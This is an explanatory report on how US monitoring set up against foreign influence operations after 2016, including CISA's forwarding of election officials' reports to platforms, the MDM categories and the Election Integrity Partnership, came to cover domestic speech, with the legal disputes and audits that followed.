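# Mission Creep in Monitoring Built Against Foreign Influence Operations, and Its Lessons for AI Monitoring

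## What was built against foreign influence operations, and what is mission creep?

A foreign influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a state, or by people working for it, to shape opinion or behaviour in another country. Russia ran one against the United States around the 2016 presidential election, much of it on social media. Over the next two years, the US government set up or enlarged several offices to detect such operations and warn the public and the platforms about them. By 2020, some of that work dealt with Americans' posts about their own elections. Critics, many of them Republicans, call this censorship by a cybersecurity agency. The officials who did the work say they were protecting elections from false information and left removal decisions to the platforms.

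### The 2016 campaign and its measured effect

The Internet Research Agency was an organisation in St Petersburg, owned by the businessman Yevgeniy Prigozhin, whose staff ran social media accounts under the names of invented Americans. The main congressional account is the second volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, released with bipartisan backing in October 2019. The committee put the Agency's running costs at about $1.25 million a month and counted more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. The Agency's advertisements drew much of the early press coverage but were a small part of this activity, with nearly 3,400 bought for about $100,000 over two years.

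The committee concluded that the Agency worked to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton, at the Kremlin's direction. Most of the material, though, concerned divisive subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights, and the Agency posted more after election day than before. Its staff also got unwitting Americans to sign petitions and help promote rallies.

The best evidence on whether any of this changed votes came years later. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and shared their Twitter account names. The researchers collected the posts from every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts Twitter had identified as Russian. They could then compare each person's views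 and voting intention in April with those in October, just before the election, and with the vote the person reported afterwards.

Russian posts reached many feeds, perhaps those of 32 million American users, but exposure was very uneven. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mostly to people who already leaned towards Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. They estimated the effect on Trump's vote at −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

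The study covers only Twitter and leaves out the Russian military intelligence service's release of hacked documents. It counts people as exposed if a post was in their feed, without knowing whether they read it. Because the data are observational, the researchers decline to call the relationships causal. They also suggest that the campaign may have had most of its effect indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, a report from the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority under Ted Cruz, cites the study as having demonstrated that Russian operations on Twitter played no meaningful role in Trump's victory. The researchers' own conclusion is similar but somewhat less firm.

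Few respondents followed the Russian accounts directly. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that respondents had chosen to follow. An analyst who traced a Russian post through Twitter in 2016 would therefore have spent most of the time looking at Americans.

### Four bodies and their mandates

The study appeared in January 2023, so the officials who designed the response had evidence of the campaign's scale and intent but no measurement of its effect. In October 2016 an FBI contractor had analysed a network of 13 pro-Russian Twitter accounts, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had told Twitter before the election. Twitter's general counsel told the committee that, to the company's knowledge, the government had sent it nothing about state-sponsored information operations before the vote. Much of the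 response aimed to ensure that such warnings reached the companies.

In autumn 2017, FBI Director Christopher Wray founded the Foreign Influence Task Force. According to the FBI announcement that HSToday reprinted, its job was to identify and counteract malign foreign influence operations aimed at the United States. The FBI said these include covert actions by foreign governments to influence American political sentiment or public discourse. The mandate is defined by who is acting, so a post by an American acting alone falls outside it.

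The State Department's Global Engagement Center also focused on foreign activity. The law required it to lead and coordinate the whole government's work against foreign disinformation, but The Washington Times (2022) reported that an inspector general found it had fallen short in that role. In practice, it identified campaigns abroad and passed its analyses to other departments. The government has since closed both the Center and the FBI task force, according to The National Interest (2026).

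At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen set up the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force in 2018. The Senate Commerce Committee dates it to March, while CISA's *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force*, a web page from 2020, gives May. Its published charge was to help the American people understand the risks from foreign influence operations and act to reduce them, with the FBI as the government's lead on the subject. *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, instead says the task force was created to focus on disinformation about election infrastructure, and mentions no limit to foreign sources.

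The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) came last. Both chambers of Congress unanimously passed the act that created it, and President Trump signed it on 16 November 2018. The act turned an existing DHS directorate into a separate agency responsible for protecting federal networks and helping to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial networks, from physical and cyber threats. Its remit included elections because the Obama administration had designated election infrastructure as critical after the 2016 vote. The task force soon became part of the new agency.

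The Senate Commerce Committee concludes that CISA never had legal authority for this work, and says Congress did not discuss disinformation when it passed the act. Geoffrey Hale, who directed CISA's election security work, told the committee's staff that the agency's authority had been sufficient, but he did not cite a provision. The DHS Office of Inspector General took a middle position, holding that CISA could counter only disinformation that threatens critical infrastructure or cybersecurity. That standard limits the subject of the disinformation but not who spreads it.

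In October 2019, when all four bodies were already at work, the Senate Intelligence Committee recommended closer information sharing between companies and government, and an interagency task force to monitor how foreign nations used social media against democracy. It made these recommendations in *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019), the announcement of its second volume. Both parties supported the project in its early years, and its stated target was foreign.

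### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

CISA sorted harmful content into three categories, which officials shortened to MDM. Its web page *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation* defines misinformation as false content that nobody made or spread in order to do harm. Disinformation is false content that someone made on purpose to "mislead, harm, or manipulate" a person, group, organisation or country. Malinformation is "based on fact, but used out of context" for the same ends, and CISA's example is a video edited to remove important context.

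CISA introduces the three categories as tactics of foreign influence and commits itself to protecting privacy, free speech and civil liberties. But none of the definitions mentions foreign origin, so they apply equally to domestic speech. An American who posts the wrong closing time for a polling station in good faith has spread misinformation in CISA's sense, and one who quotes a true statistic in a misleading way to damage a candidate may have spread malinformation.

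Defining content this way was practical because a reader can often check whether a post is false long before anyone can establish who is behind it. Facebook had a similar policy on fake accounts. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2018 that the company took down inauthentic activity whether its aim was foreign or domestic, and that "a lot more of the activity is domestic". Facebook was free to do this as a private company, but a government agency doing the same would be passing judgment on what citizens say.

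### Mission creep and how to measure it

Mission creep is the gradual extension of a programme beyond its authorised or publicly stated purpose. The closest scholarly work is on "function creep", the same idea applied to technology. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines function creep as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

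Under Koops's definition, a system must first have a proper activity, meaning some accepted account of what it is for. The change must be transformative, so that the system ends up doing a different kind of thing rather than more of the same. It must also be imperceptible, which separates creep from ordinary change. When a legislature debates a new use for a database and votes for it, people may dislike the result, but they had a chance to object. With creep, each step looks like a small extension of the last, and people see the difference in kind only when they compare the end with the beginning. The change is therefore "contestable", and on Koops's account, calling something function creep is partly a demand for the debate that never took place.

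An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, objects to treating mission creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so anyone who builds one should expect it to be repurposed. This matters for policy because investigating creep when it happens may be enough if it is an occasional accident, but limits have to be in place from the start if it is normal.

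Identifying mission creep or function creep requires a baseline, and the baseline for the DHS work is disputed. If the task force existed to counter foreign influence, as its name suggests, a rumour that began with a voter in Arizona was outside its purpose. If it existed to counter false claims about election infrastructure, as the Inspector General's office wrote, home-grown rumours about voting machines were always within its purpose. Two official reviews could therefore fault the same programme for opposite reasons. In 2022 the Inspector General's office criticised DHS for lacking a unified strategy against disinformation from "both foreign and domestic sources", while the Senate Commerce Committee later treated the attention to domestic sources as the central abuse.

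This report breaks a programme's scope into four dimensions because a single verdict of "creep" or "no creep" would leave out too much. The dimensions are the report's own, and neither the courts nor Koops use them.

- Whose activity the programme watches. The DHS task force had foreign influence in its name, and the CISA team that took over from it in January 2021 dealt with domestic sources as well.
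- On what subjects. CISA's public material on disinformation began with elections and later covered COVID-19 and vaccines.
- What the programme does about what it finds. The task force's published charge was to inform the public, and CISA also forwarded election officials' reports of suspect posts to social media companies, a practice known as switchboarding.
- Who does the work. CISA's own staff forwarded those reports in 2020, and by the 2022 elections a non-profit with DHS funding, the Center for Internet Security, was doing so, according to testimony that the Senate Commerce Committee cites.

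A programme can widen along one of these dimensions without widening along the others. An agency that forwards an American's post giving the wrong date for an election has widened whose activity it watches, but not the subject it covers. Widening is not necessarily wrong, because some of it is lawful and sensible, and some may follow from a fair reading of the original mandate.

### Why the origin of a post matters in law

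The First Amendment generally protects false speech from government restriction. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about having received a military decoration. The lead opinion, joined by four of the nine justices, rejected a general exception for false statements, though the government can still punish particular kinds of harmful lies, such as fraud. The amendment does not restrain private companies, so a platform may delete a false post that no official could lawfully ban. The difficult cases arise when an official asks the platform to delete it. Officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it. For example, an official can point out that a post gives the wrong election date and ask for its removal, but cannot threaten to punish the company if it refuses. Informal coercive pressure of this kind is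 called jawboning. FIRE, a free-speech organisation that campaigns against jawboning, accepts that many government contacts with social media companies are constitutional, and asks for openness about them so that the public can tell which are not. The DHS Office of Inspector General recorded that CISA, part of DHS, could not collect and share social media posts where doing so would disadvantage people with a particular viewpoint, and had to consider the rights of those who read the posts as well as those who wrote them.

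## How did CISA's work come to cover domestic speech?

Much of what outsiders know about CISA's handling of social media posts comes from Brian Scully, who joined the Countering Foreign Influence Task Force as its deputy head in spring 2018 and took charge the following January. He still led its successor, the MDM team, when a lawyer for Missouri questioned him under oath on 12 January 2023. Missouri and Louisiana were suing the federal government over its contacts with social media companies, and they later gave the transcript to the Supreme Court in the State of Missouri's *Supplemental Appendix to Respondents' Response to Petitioners' Third Supplemental Memorandum* (2023). Scully was defending his own work, and he called his memory for timelines "awful". But he answered in detail, and readers can check some of his answers against the emails that the lawyers attached.

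### From foreign influence to election security

After joining CISA, the task force moved into the agency's Election Security Initiative. The Senate Commerce Committee describes the Initiative as the task force made permanent, while the DHS Office of Inspector General describes the task force as the Initiative's staff working with analysts from DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. Under either description, a team named for foreign influence was now part of an office that dealt with elections.

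Most of the team's work was educational. The team published graphic novels about foreign influence and, for the 2020 vote, a web page called Rumor vs. Reality that rebutted common false claims about election security. CISA also began meeting with the companies in 2018. Scully recalled that they met quarterly or less often until 2020, when the meetings became monthly and then more frequent as the election approached. Representatives of the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also attended.

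At these meetings the companies sometimes described changes to their rules on election content. Scully did not recall anyone at CISA asking for such changes, though he would not swear that it never happened. The Senate Commerce Committee points out that he did ask the companies for one-page summaries of their moderation rules to share with election officials. Officials who read these would have a better idea of which posts were worth reporting.

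### How a post travelled from an election office to Twitter

CISA began switchboarding because it noticed in the 2018 midterms that most local election offices had too few staff to look for false claims about their own jurisdictions. Scully testified that CISA did not want to search for such posts itself but was willing to forward what officials found. The DHS Office of Inspector General dates the first of these notices to 2018, citing CISA's website and an internal document.

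An email exchange from the 2020 election shows the full process. The Senate Commerce Committee reprints the exchange, which was an exhibit to Scully's deposition. An official at Maryland's state election board emailed Scully a few tweets about mail-in ballots, and Scully forwarded the email to Twitter. Twitter replied at once that it would "escalate" the tweets, and later confirmed that it had "actioned" them for breaking its policies. Actioning a post can mean deleting it, labeling it or limiting its spread.

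The Maryland official wrote to Scully directly. Most reports in 2020 came through the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that later took over the work. Others went to CISA's operations centre or to a CISA employee the reporting official already knew, often Matthew Masterson, a senior election security adviser. The Center also sent some reports to the companies itself, as did the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of research organisations, and Twitter eventually complained about duplicates. The Louisiana Attorney General's office, one of the plaintiffs, estimated that six or more CISA officials worked in shifts, including nights and weekends. The Senate Commerce Committee has not obtained CISA's log of the reports it forwarded and gives no total.

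CISA attached a disclaimer to these emails, and the DHS Office of Inspector General reproduces the text. In it, CISA told the companies that it was forwarding the information unedited, that it "neither has nor seeks the ability to remove or edit" posts, and that it made no recommendation about what to do with them. It promised to take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", in response to a company's decision. It also said that it might share the same information with law enforcement or intelligence agencies, which may have been less reassuring to a company than the rest.

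Scully said the purpose was to make companies aware of possible disinformation. CISA understood that they might then apply their moderation policies, he said, but the decision was theirs. John Sauer, the lawyer questioning him, suggested that a company could not have moderated a post that nobody had brought to its attention. "Yeah, I suppose that's true, as far as I'm aware of it," Scully answered. The Senate Commerce Committee describes this as an acknowledgement that the platforms would otherwise have left the posts alone, which is firmer than what he said, since a company might have found a post another way. But both sides' accounts can be true, because Twitter judged the Maryland tweets by its own rules and looked at them when it did because a federal agency had sent them. Whether such a request could amount to coercion was a question for the courts.

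CISA's team did not check whether the posts election officials sent in came from foreign or domestic sources before passing them along. When Sauer asked whether only a small share of CISA's reports concerned foreign interference, Scully replied that "CISA does not do attribution". Because the team did not analyse the posts, it could not know what percentage was foreign.

CISA worked this way in 2020, when Donald Trump was president. Masterson, who forwarded officials' emails to Scully's team, was a political appointee. In its report's subtitle, the Senate Commerce Committee blames the Biden administration for converting CISA into "the Thought Police", but the exchanges with companies that the report reproduces come from the 2020 campaign. Other Republicans date the change earlier. Representative Dan Bishop said at a May 2023 hearing he chaired, published as the House Committee on Homeland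 Security's *Censorship Laundering* (2023), that "mission creep" had turned CISA towards domestic sources by the 2020 election. Scully's testimony supports Bishop's date, at least for switchboarding.

### The new name in January 2021

CISA replaced the task force with the MDM team in January 2021. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, it made the change to gain "more flexibility to focus on general MDM". Bob Kolasky ran the part of CISA that housed the team. In a July 2022 column quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that officials had disbanded the task force at the start of the new administration because they saw a security risk in false information from "both foreign and domestic bad actors".

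The task force was already switchboarding Americans' posts when it was renamed the MDM team in January 2021. Scully, who later led the MDM team, agreed under questioning that it was the old task force renamed. But the new name made it harder for officials inside the department to object. Before the change, a sceptical official could ask why a task force on foreign influence was handling an American's tweet. Afterwards, the official answer was that the team's remit was no longer limited to foreign influence.

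The team had about 15 full- and part-time staff. One CISA official told the Inspector General's auditors that the team countered all types of disinformation so that it could respond to current events, and its public materials eventually covered COVID-19 and 5G phone networks. The range of subjects grew much less in switchboarding. Scully testified that, as far as he knew, CISA never forwarded a post about COVID-19 to a company. Bishop's charge at the hearing that the same network with the same tools had "censored dozens of purportedly false COVID–19 narratives" therefore goes further than the record supports. Other organisations monitored posts about vaccines, but the evidence does not show that CISA forwarded them to companies.

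### When did switchboarding stop?

Accounts of when CISA stopped switchboarding seem to conflict. The Supreme Court later put the end in mid-2022, while others hold that CISA did no switchboarding for that year's midterm elections. Scully's testimony mostly reconciles them. His supervisor, Geoffrey Hale, told him that CISA would not do switchboarding in 2022, and he believed that the instruction came from the agency's director, Jen Easterly. He placed the decision between mid-April and early May 2022, but he also said, "We didn't do switchboarding in 2022." So CISA formally decided in the spring to stop, and it probably forwarded its last post before then.

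It is hard to say how much older it is. Scully's examples come from 2020, and he was at the National Security Council for all of 2021. The Senate Commerce Committee cites a December 2021 email in which a lawyer working for Twitter summarised the occasions when CISA had raised concerns or forwarded an official's message and Twitter had acted. The summary does not show that any of those occasions fell in 2021. The committee also offers the summary as evidence that CISA "directly instructed" companies to moderate particular posts, but a list of concerns and forwarded emails does not show that.

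Scully testified that CISA stopped switchboarding because it took up a lot of staff time and CISA had never wanted the role. CISA had continued in 2020 because election officials asked it to until they could find a replacement. The Senate Commerce Committee stresses that he did not mention constitutional doubts. But Scully was passing on someone else's decision, and it came in the same few weeks as a public row over a new DHS disinformation board.

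After CISA withdrew, the Center for Internet Security continued the reporting for the 2022 elections. The federal government, mainly through DHS, gave the Center $38.1 million that year, although the sum covers the whole organisation, which also runs a cybersecurity information service for state and local governments. The Senate Commerce Committee says that CISA kept coordinating with the groups that took over. Its evidence is a remark by Scully about managing duplicate reports, but in the transcript that the State of Missouri filed, that remark comes from a discussion of 2020.

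### The Disinformation Governance Board and the advisory subcommittee

While CISA was giving up forwarding individual posts, its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was trying to organise its disinformation work more tightly. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told a House committee in April 2022 that DHS had set up a Disinformation Governance Board. Internal documents that a whistleblower passed to Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Josh Hawley gave some idea of the board's purpose.

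In a June 2022 letter to Mayorkas, Grassley and Hawley (2022) wrote that the Disinformation Governance Board's charter was dated 24 February 2022 and followed a September 2021 memo that Under Secretary Robert Silvers helped to prepare. The senators accepted that CISA and the other DHS agencies would keep their normal operational functions. But those agencies would have had to coordinate any MDM funding proposal with the board before submitting it, which would have given the board more influence than a discussion forum has. DHS defended itself in a fact sheet, preserved in Media Bias/Fact Check's *DHS Disinformation Governance Board Fact Sheet* (2022). DHS wrote that it found disinformation through public sources, research and partner agencies, then shared factual information in response. About CISA, it wrote only that the agency worked with the private sector to reduce the risk to critical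 infrastructure.

DHS paused its Disinformation Governance Board three weeks after Mayorkas announced it and never revived it, so the board is better evidence of the department's ambitions than of any action against people's posts.

In June 2021 CISA created a Cybersecurity Advisory Committee to get outside advice, and one of its subcommittees dealt with MDM. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington professor who helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, chaired the subcommittee. Its members included Vijaya Gadde, who oversaw content policy at Twitter. The Senate Commerce Committee objects to the members' politics and quotes Starbird's posts against Trump. Their jobs raise a problem regardless of party, because Gadde was advising an agency that had sent her own company posts to review, and Starbird came from a project that had done similar work.

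The full committee met in Austin on 22 June 2022 and unanimously approved the subcommittee's advice. Nobody had asked to make a public comment, according to CISA's (2022) summary of the meeting. The committee advised CISA to concentrate on MDM that could undermine "critical functions" of American society, which included courts and public health measures as well as elections. It also advised CISA to respond quickly to new rumours, help correct them, and support outside groups that did the same. The response could be "actor-agnostic", though the members wanted special attention given to foreign threats.

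This advice would have extended CISA's work to subjects well beyond elections. It would also have made a policy of disregarding where a post came from, as Scully's team had done since 2020. But the recommendations the Senate Commerce Committee sets out concern public communication and correction, and none proposes forwarding posts to companies, which CISA had stopped doing about two months earlier. The subcommittee disbanded in 2023.

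CISA's partners included the national associations of secretaries of state and of state election directors, the officials for whom it had been forwarding posts. According to the House majority's findings, which the Senate Commerce Committee repeats, both associations advised CISA to leave MDM work because so much MDM was domestic. They noted that it was often "difficult to determine whether a foreign adversary is involved".

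### The web page and the House report

In July 2021, CISA still stated on its MDM web page that it made social media companies and law enforcement aware of disinformation, as the DHS Office of Inspector General noted in a footnote. In 2023 CISA rewrote the page under the title *Foreign Influence Operations and Disinformation*, presenting the three MDM categories as tactics of foreign influence. The new page does not mention passing posts to companies.

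The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff published an interim report on 26 June 2023 through a subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government. The report said that CISA had "metastasized into the nerve center" of federal surveillance and censorship on social media, and that it had tried to "camouflage" this in 2022 and 2023 as criticism grew, according to passages quoted in The Federalist's *Biden Admin Grew Censorship Complex To Silence True But Inconvenient Malinformation* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) summarised the central finding as CISA having shifted from foreign disinformation to misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (MDM) from domestic sources.

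The new wording alone does not show why CISA changed the page. CISA may simply have been correcting it, since the agency had stopped switchboarding in 2022 and the old wording was out of date. But a correction did not require putting the word "foreign" back in the title, and a visitor who read only the new version would not learn that CISA had ever handled domestic posts.

### Did the CISA Act allow it?

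The House majority's staff accused CISA of "far exceeding its statutory authority". The Senate Commerce Committee's majority made the same argument at greater length in 2025. Everyone agrees that Congress gave CISA the job of helping to protect critical infrastructure, but there is a dispute about whether a false statement can threaten that infrastructure.

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so vital that losing them would do severe damage to security, the economy or public health. When Secretary Jeh Johnson added election infrastructure in January 2017, he defined it as storage sites, polling places, vote-counting sites, and technology such as registration databases, voting machines and systems for reporting results. The Senate majority argues that misinformation affects none of these, because it may change how people vote but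 the machines and buildings still work as before.

DHS officials answered that the harm can be indirect. Scully testified that false posts about the 2020 election threatened infrastructure's finances and reputation, among other things. A DHS advisory council wrote in August 2022 that disinformation "undermines confidence in the security of U.S. elections". Easterly went furthest. In a 2021 talk, which Bishop played at his hearing, she said, "The most important critical infrastructure there is, is our cognitive infrastructure." When Sauer asked Scully whether critical infrastructure included cognitive infrastructure, Scully replied, "not through national policy".

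Easterly's version is too broad. Banks, hospitals and power companies all depend on the public believing true things about them, so a mandate to protect "cognitive infrastructure" would cover false beliefs on almost any subject. A narrower defence is more plausible. A post with the wrong address for a polling place can stop a voter from using a facility on Johnson's list, much as a locked door would. Bishop himself opened the hearing by saying that nobody was defending posts with incorrect voting locations meant to prevent people from voting, though he did not concede that CISA was the right body to act on them. The narrower defence is harder to apply to claims that officials had rigged the count, because those claims damage trust in a voting system without keeping anyone from using it.

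CISA's defenders can also point to the text of the act, which lists coordinating with non-federal bodies among the director's main functions. Carrying messages between state officials and companies looks like coordination, but the coordination must serve CISA's "cybersecurity and critical infrastructure activities", so this argument also depends on what counts as infrastructure. The cybersecurity half of the mandate helps them even less, because Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as an action "not protected by the First Amendment", which leaves out most false political speech.

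Officials' words and actions at the time also favour the critics, though less decisively. Masterson told senators in 2018 that the directorate that became CISA gave election offices voluntary help with cybersecurity, and did not mention policing speech. The directorate's budget request for 2019 included no operations on MDM or foreign influence. A defender could reply that DHS's task force was already working when Congress passed the act, and that Congress did nothing to stop it.

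In January 2024 the Senate majority asked DHS to name its legal basis. DHS took four months to reply and cited no statute. The most damaging statement came from a sympathetic source, the Election Integrity Partnership, which wrote in its 2021 report that no federal agency concentrated on domestic election misinformation or had authority over it. Scully could not recall ever discussing the question of legal authority with anyone, and the social media companies that answered the committee had not examined it.

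Democrats on the House committee defended the work as necessary. Glenn Ivey, the senior Democrat at Bishop's hearing, pointed to false claims that Trump had won in 2020 and to the propaganda that had drawn some mass shooters towards white supremacy. He argued that such threats come from within the country as well as from abroad. That is a reason for Congress to consider giving some agency the task, but it does not show that Congress had given it to CISA.

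### An audit of coordination

The DHS Office of Inspector General audited this work while it was going on, from January 2021 to February 2022, and published its report in August 2022. The auditors interviewed staff at CISA and other DHS agencies, and officials from the Justice Department, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Their stated aim was to determine how DHS coordinated its efforts against disinformation on social media, both within the department and with outsiders.

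The auditors found confusion, which they attributed partly to DHS having had four acting secretaries in less than two years. Intelligence officials were unsure whether CISA or the Office of Intelligence and Analysis was in charge, and one doubted that CISA's myth-busting website was doing enough. The auditors' only recommendation was that DHS develop a unified strategy, and the department agreed. The Washington Examiner's *DHS watchdog calls for 'unified' disinformation strategy following disinfo board collapse* noted that they did not call for the return of the Disinformation Governance Board.

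The audit did not test whether CISA was staying within its purpose, which would have meant comparing its conduct with its legal limits. The auditors took their criteria from two presidential directives, a 2019 counterterrorism strategy and a 2020 threat assessment, all of which concern what DHS should protect against. They did record the legal limits, including CISA's duty to consider Americans' free speech, but listed them as a reason why DHS agencies "cannot address the full range of potential threats", and wrote that a common strategy would help to address them.

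The Inspector General's staff also did not look closely at the forwarded posts. They reported that the department's civil rights office had reviewed the Office of Intelligence and Analysis's products and found no violation of citizens' rights, but they mentioned no such review of what CISA sent to companies. They also never interviewed the companies. The Senate Commerce Committee found that they asked CISA for its contacts on 23 June 2021, asked again on 7 July, and dropped the request a week later. In a group chat on 13 July, Meta's head of security policy told other companies that CISA had warned of a "pretty tricky context" for answering questions. The committee calls this a deliberate delay of months, though the dates it gives cover three weeks, and the Inspector General's office told the committee that it had run out of time for interviews. Still, the chat suggests that CISA was in no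 hurry to help.

The recommendation had little effect. DHS told the Inspector General's office that it was creating an Emerging Technology Group, and the office closed the matter on that basis, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. DHS then put the group on hold for more than a year without telling the office, which found out only when the committee's staff asked about it. A later audit, which CyberScoop reported after the Supreme Court had dismissed the states' case, found that CISA was reluctant to do much about disinformation, partly because of the lawsuits. The auditors also blamed a lack of direction from DHS, which had still not updated the plans that would define CISA's role.

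## What did the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project do?

Four research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership in July 2020 to search for posts making false claims about the coming vote, a task CISA preferred not to do itself. They reported some of what they found to social media companies. In 2021 the same groups and some new partners ran the Virality Project, which tracked rumours about COVID-19 vaccines. Republican investigators came to see both projects as a way for the government to censor Americans through private groups. The researchers say they did independent academic work and published it as they went.

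### How the partnership began

The Election Integrity Partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), gives the researchers' own account of how the partnership began. The idea came from four students whom the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university centre that studies misuse of the internet, had funded to do volunteer internships at CISA. State and local election officials had nowhere to send a rumour for analysis. CISA could help them with cybersecurity, the FBI could enforce election law, and the intelligence agencies could watch foreign governments, but no agency had the job of monitoring and correcting false claims that began with Americans. The researchers thought this gap had legal causes. The First Amendment would probably rule out police action against such claims, and the intelligence agencies face limits on what they may do inside the country.

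The students took the problem to the Observatory's leaders. The first discussion was on 23 June 2020, and a meeting to present the idea to CISA followed on 9 July. The partnership formed on 26 July, 100 days before the election. The Observatory, directed by Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, had three partners: the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council (a think tank), and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. The four groups never created a legal entity and relied on good-faith agreements. At its busiest the project had 120 analysts, many of them students.

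### Did CISA outsource the work?

Critics accept most of this chronology but draw a different conclusion. Weingarten (2023), a journalist at RealClearInvestigations who had testified to the House committee investigating the partnership, argued that officials had identified work the government could not lawfully do and helped create a private group to do it. The best evidence for this reading is a July 2020 email quoted by The Maine Wire (2023). In it, Graham Brookie, a member of the partnership who directed the Atlantic Council's lab, wrote that the founders had created the partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA" and were in weekly contact with the agency.

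House investigators interviewed Brookie and his colleagues in 2023, and the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published excerpts in *Ranking Member Thompson Issues Statement Following Repeated Extreme MAGA Republican Slander* (2023). Brookie said that he knew of no CISA officials working directly with the partnership and that, as he understood it, the agency had no formal role. The excerpts do not include an explanation of his email. Stamos said, "Nobody from the government asked us to establish EIP." Starbird said that no government partner had directed her centre's work.

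The dates support Stamos's account, since the researchers were discussing the project more than two weeks before they presented it to CISA. Brookie worked at a partner organisation and may have been repeating an imprecise version of events. But people who had worked at CISA proposed the project, and its founders consulted the agency before launching it, so CISA probably welcomed the idea even if it did not commission it.

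Public's *New Documents Reveal US Department Of Homeland Security Conspiracy* reports that CISA employed four students who were involved with the partnership. Matthew Masterson, the CISA adviser who had forwarded officials' emails to Scully's team, joined the Observatory as a fellow after leaving the agency in January 2021. Stamos started a consultancy with Christopher Krebs, the CISA director whom Trump had fired. Masterson and Krebs made these moves after the election, so they show close ties between CISA and the partnership but not who directed whom in 2020.

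The evidence on funding gives weaker support to the critics' case. Stamos and Starbird both testified that the 2020 project received no federal funds, and the National Science Foundation grants that critics often cite as its funding date from August 2021. Some of the University of Washington researchers held earlier federal grants, as *The Long Fuse* acknowledges, but the foundation had awarded those for other research.

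The Election Integrity Partnership answered its critics in a public statement that Poynter (2022) dated to 5 October 2022. It said Trump administration lawyers had reviewed its relationship with CISA and found it compatible with the agency's powers. The statement did not name the lawyers or quote their advice.

Part of the argument that CISA outsourced the policing of domestic speech rests on a misquotation. Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, helped to lead both projects. In Missouri and Louisiana's lawsuit, Judge Terry Doughty wrote four times that she had said the partnership was designed to "get around" unclear legal authorities and First Amendment questions. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, denies ever saying it. Weingarten quotes her using similar words about the "gap" in the government's powers, but there she was explaining why officials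 could not do the work, not announcing a plan to evade the law. The judge's concern does not depend on the quotation, though, because an agency that may not police domestic speech should not be able to get the same result by asking a partner to do it. Whether CISA did so depends on who chose the posts and what officials asked for, and the partnership's records contain a good deal of evidence on both.

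### What counted as election misinformation

The partnership's researchers first decided what to look for by defining four categories. After the election, they sorted every case into these categories. Some cases fit more than one, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Category | What it covered | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural interference | False or misleading information about how or when to vote | 21% |
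| Participation interference | Content that deters people from voting, such as threats or false reports of long queues | 15% |
| Fraud | Encouragement to vote illegally or destroy ballots | Under 1% |
| Delegitimisation of results | False or misleading claims that cast doubt on the results | 72% |

The definitions applied regardless of who was speaking, so a Russian agent and an Ohio voter who posted the same false claim were equally in scope. The researchers excluded comments about candidates' character or conduct. The partnership says it had no part in how platforms treated the Hunter Biden laptop story, which became a major grievance for Republicans in 2020.

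Most of the work concerned delegitimisation, the category that is hardest to police. An analyst can check an election date against an official calendar, but the researchers' example of delegitimisation was a claim of fraud "with inaccurate or missing evidence". Missing evidence is a much looser standard than falsehood, because people often voice a suspicion before anyone has investigated it. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only 42 percent of cases. The rest included posts seen by too few people to interest fact-checkers, calls to violence, and claims that nobody could readily prove or disprove.

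The partnership used the same categories to compare the published rules of 15 platforms. It first published the comparison in August and updated it until late October. According to Weingarten, Stamos later said that setting out each company's omissions in a grid "creates a lot of pressure inside of the companies". The researchers listed "tangible positive changes" among the results. Private researchers are free to lobby companies this way, but the partnership thereby helped to shape some of the rules under which it then reported posts.

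### From a rumour to a report

Analysts logged each rumour in a case file, called a ticket, using Jira, a program companies commonly use to track technical faults. A ticket could cover one post or hundreds of links. It recorded the claim, where it had spread and any fact-checks.

Junior analysts did the searching. Each followed a particular state or interest group, decided whether a post was in scope, looked for a fact-check and gave the case a priority. Senior analysts then tried to trace the claim's origin and looked for signs of coordination or foreign involvement. Managers from the four organisations decided whether to publish something about the case, keep watching it or report it to a platform. In practice, the more experienced analysts sometimes contacted platforms too.

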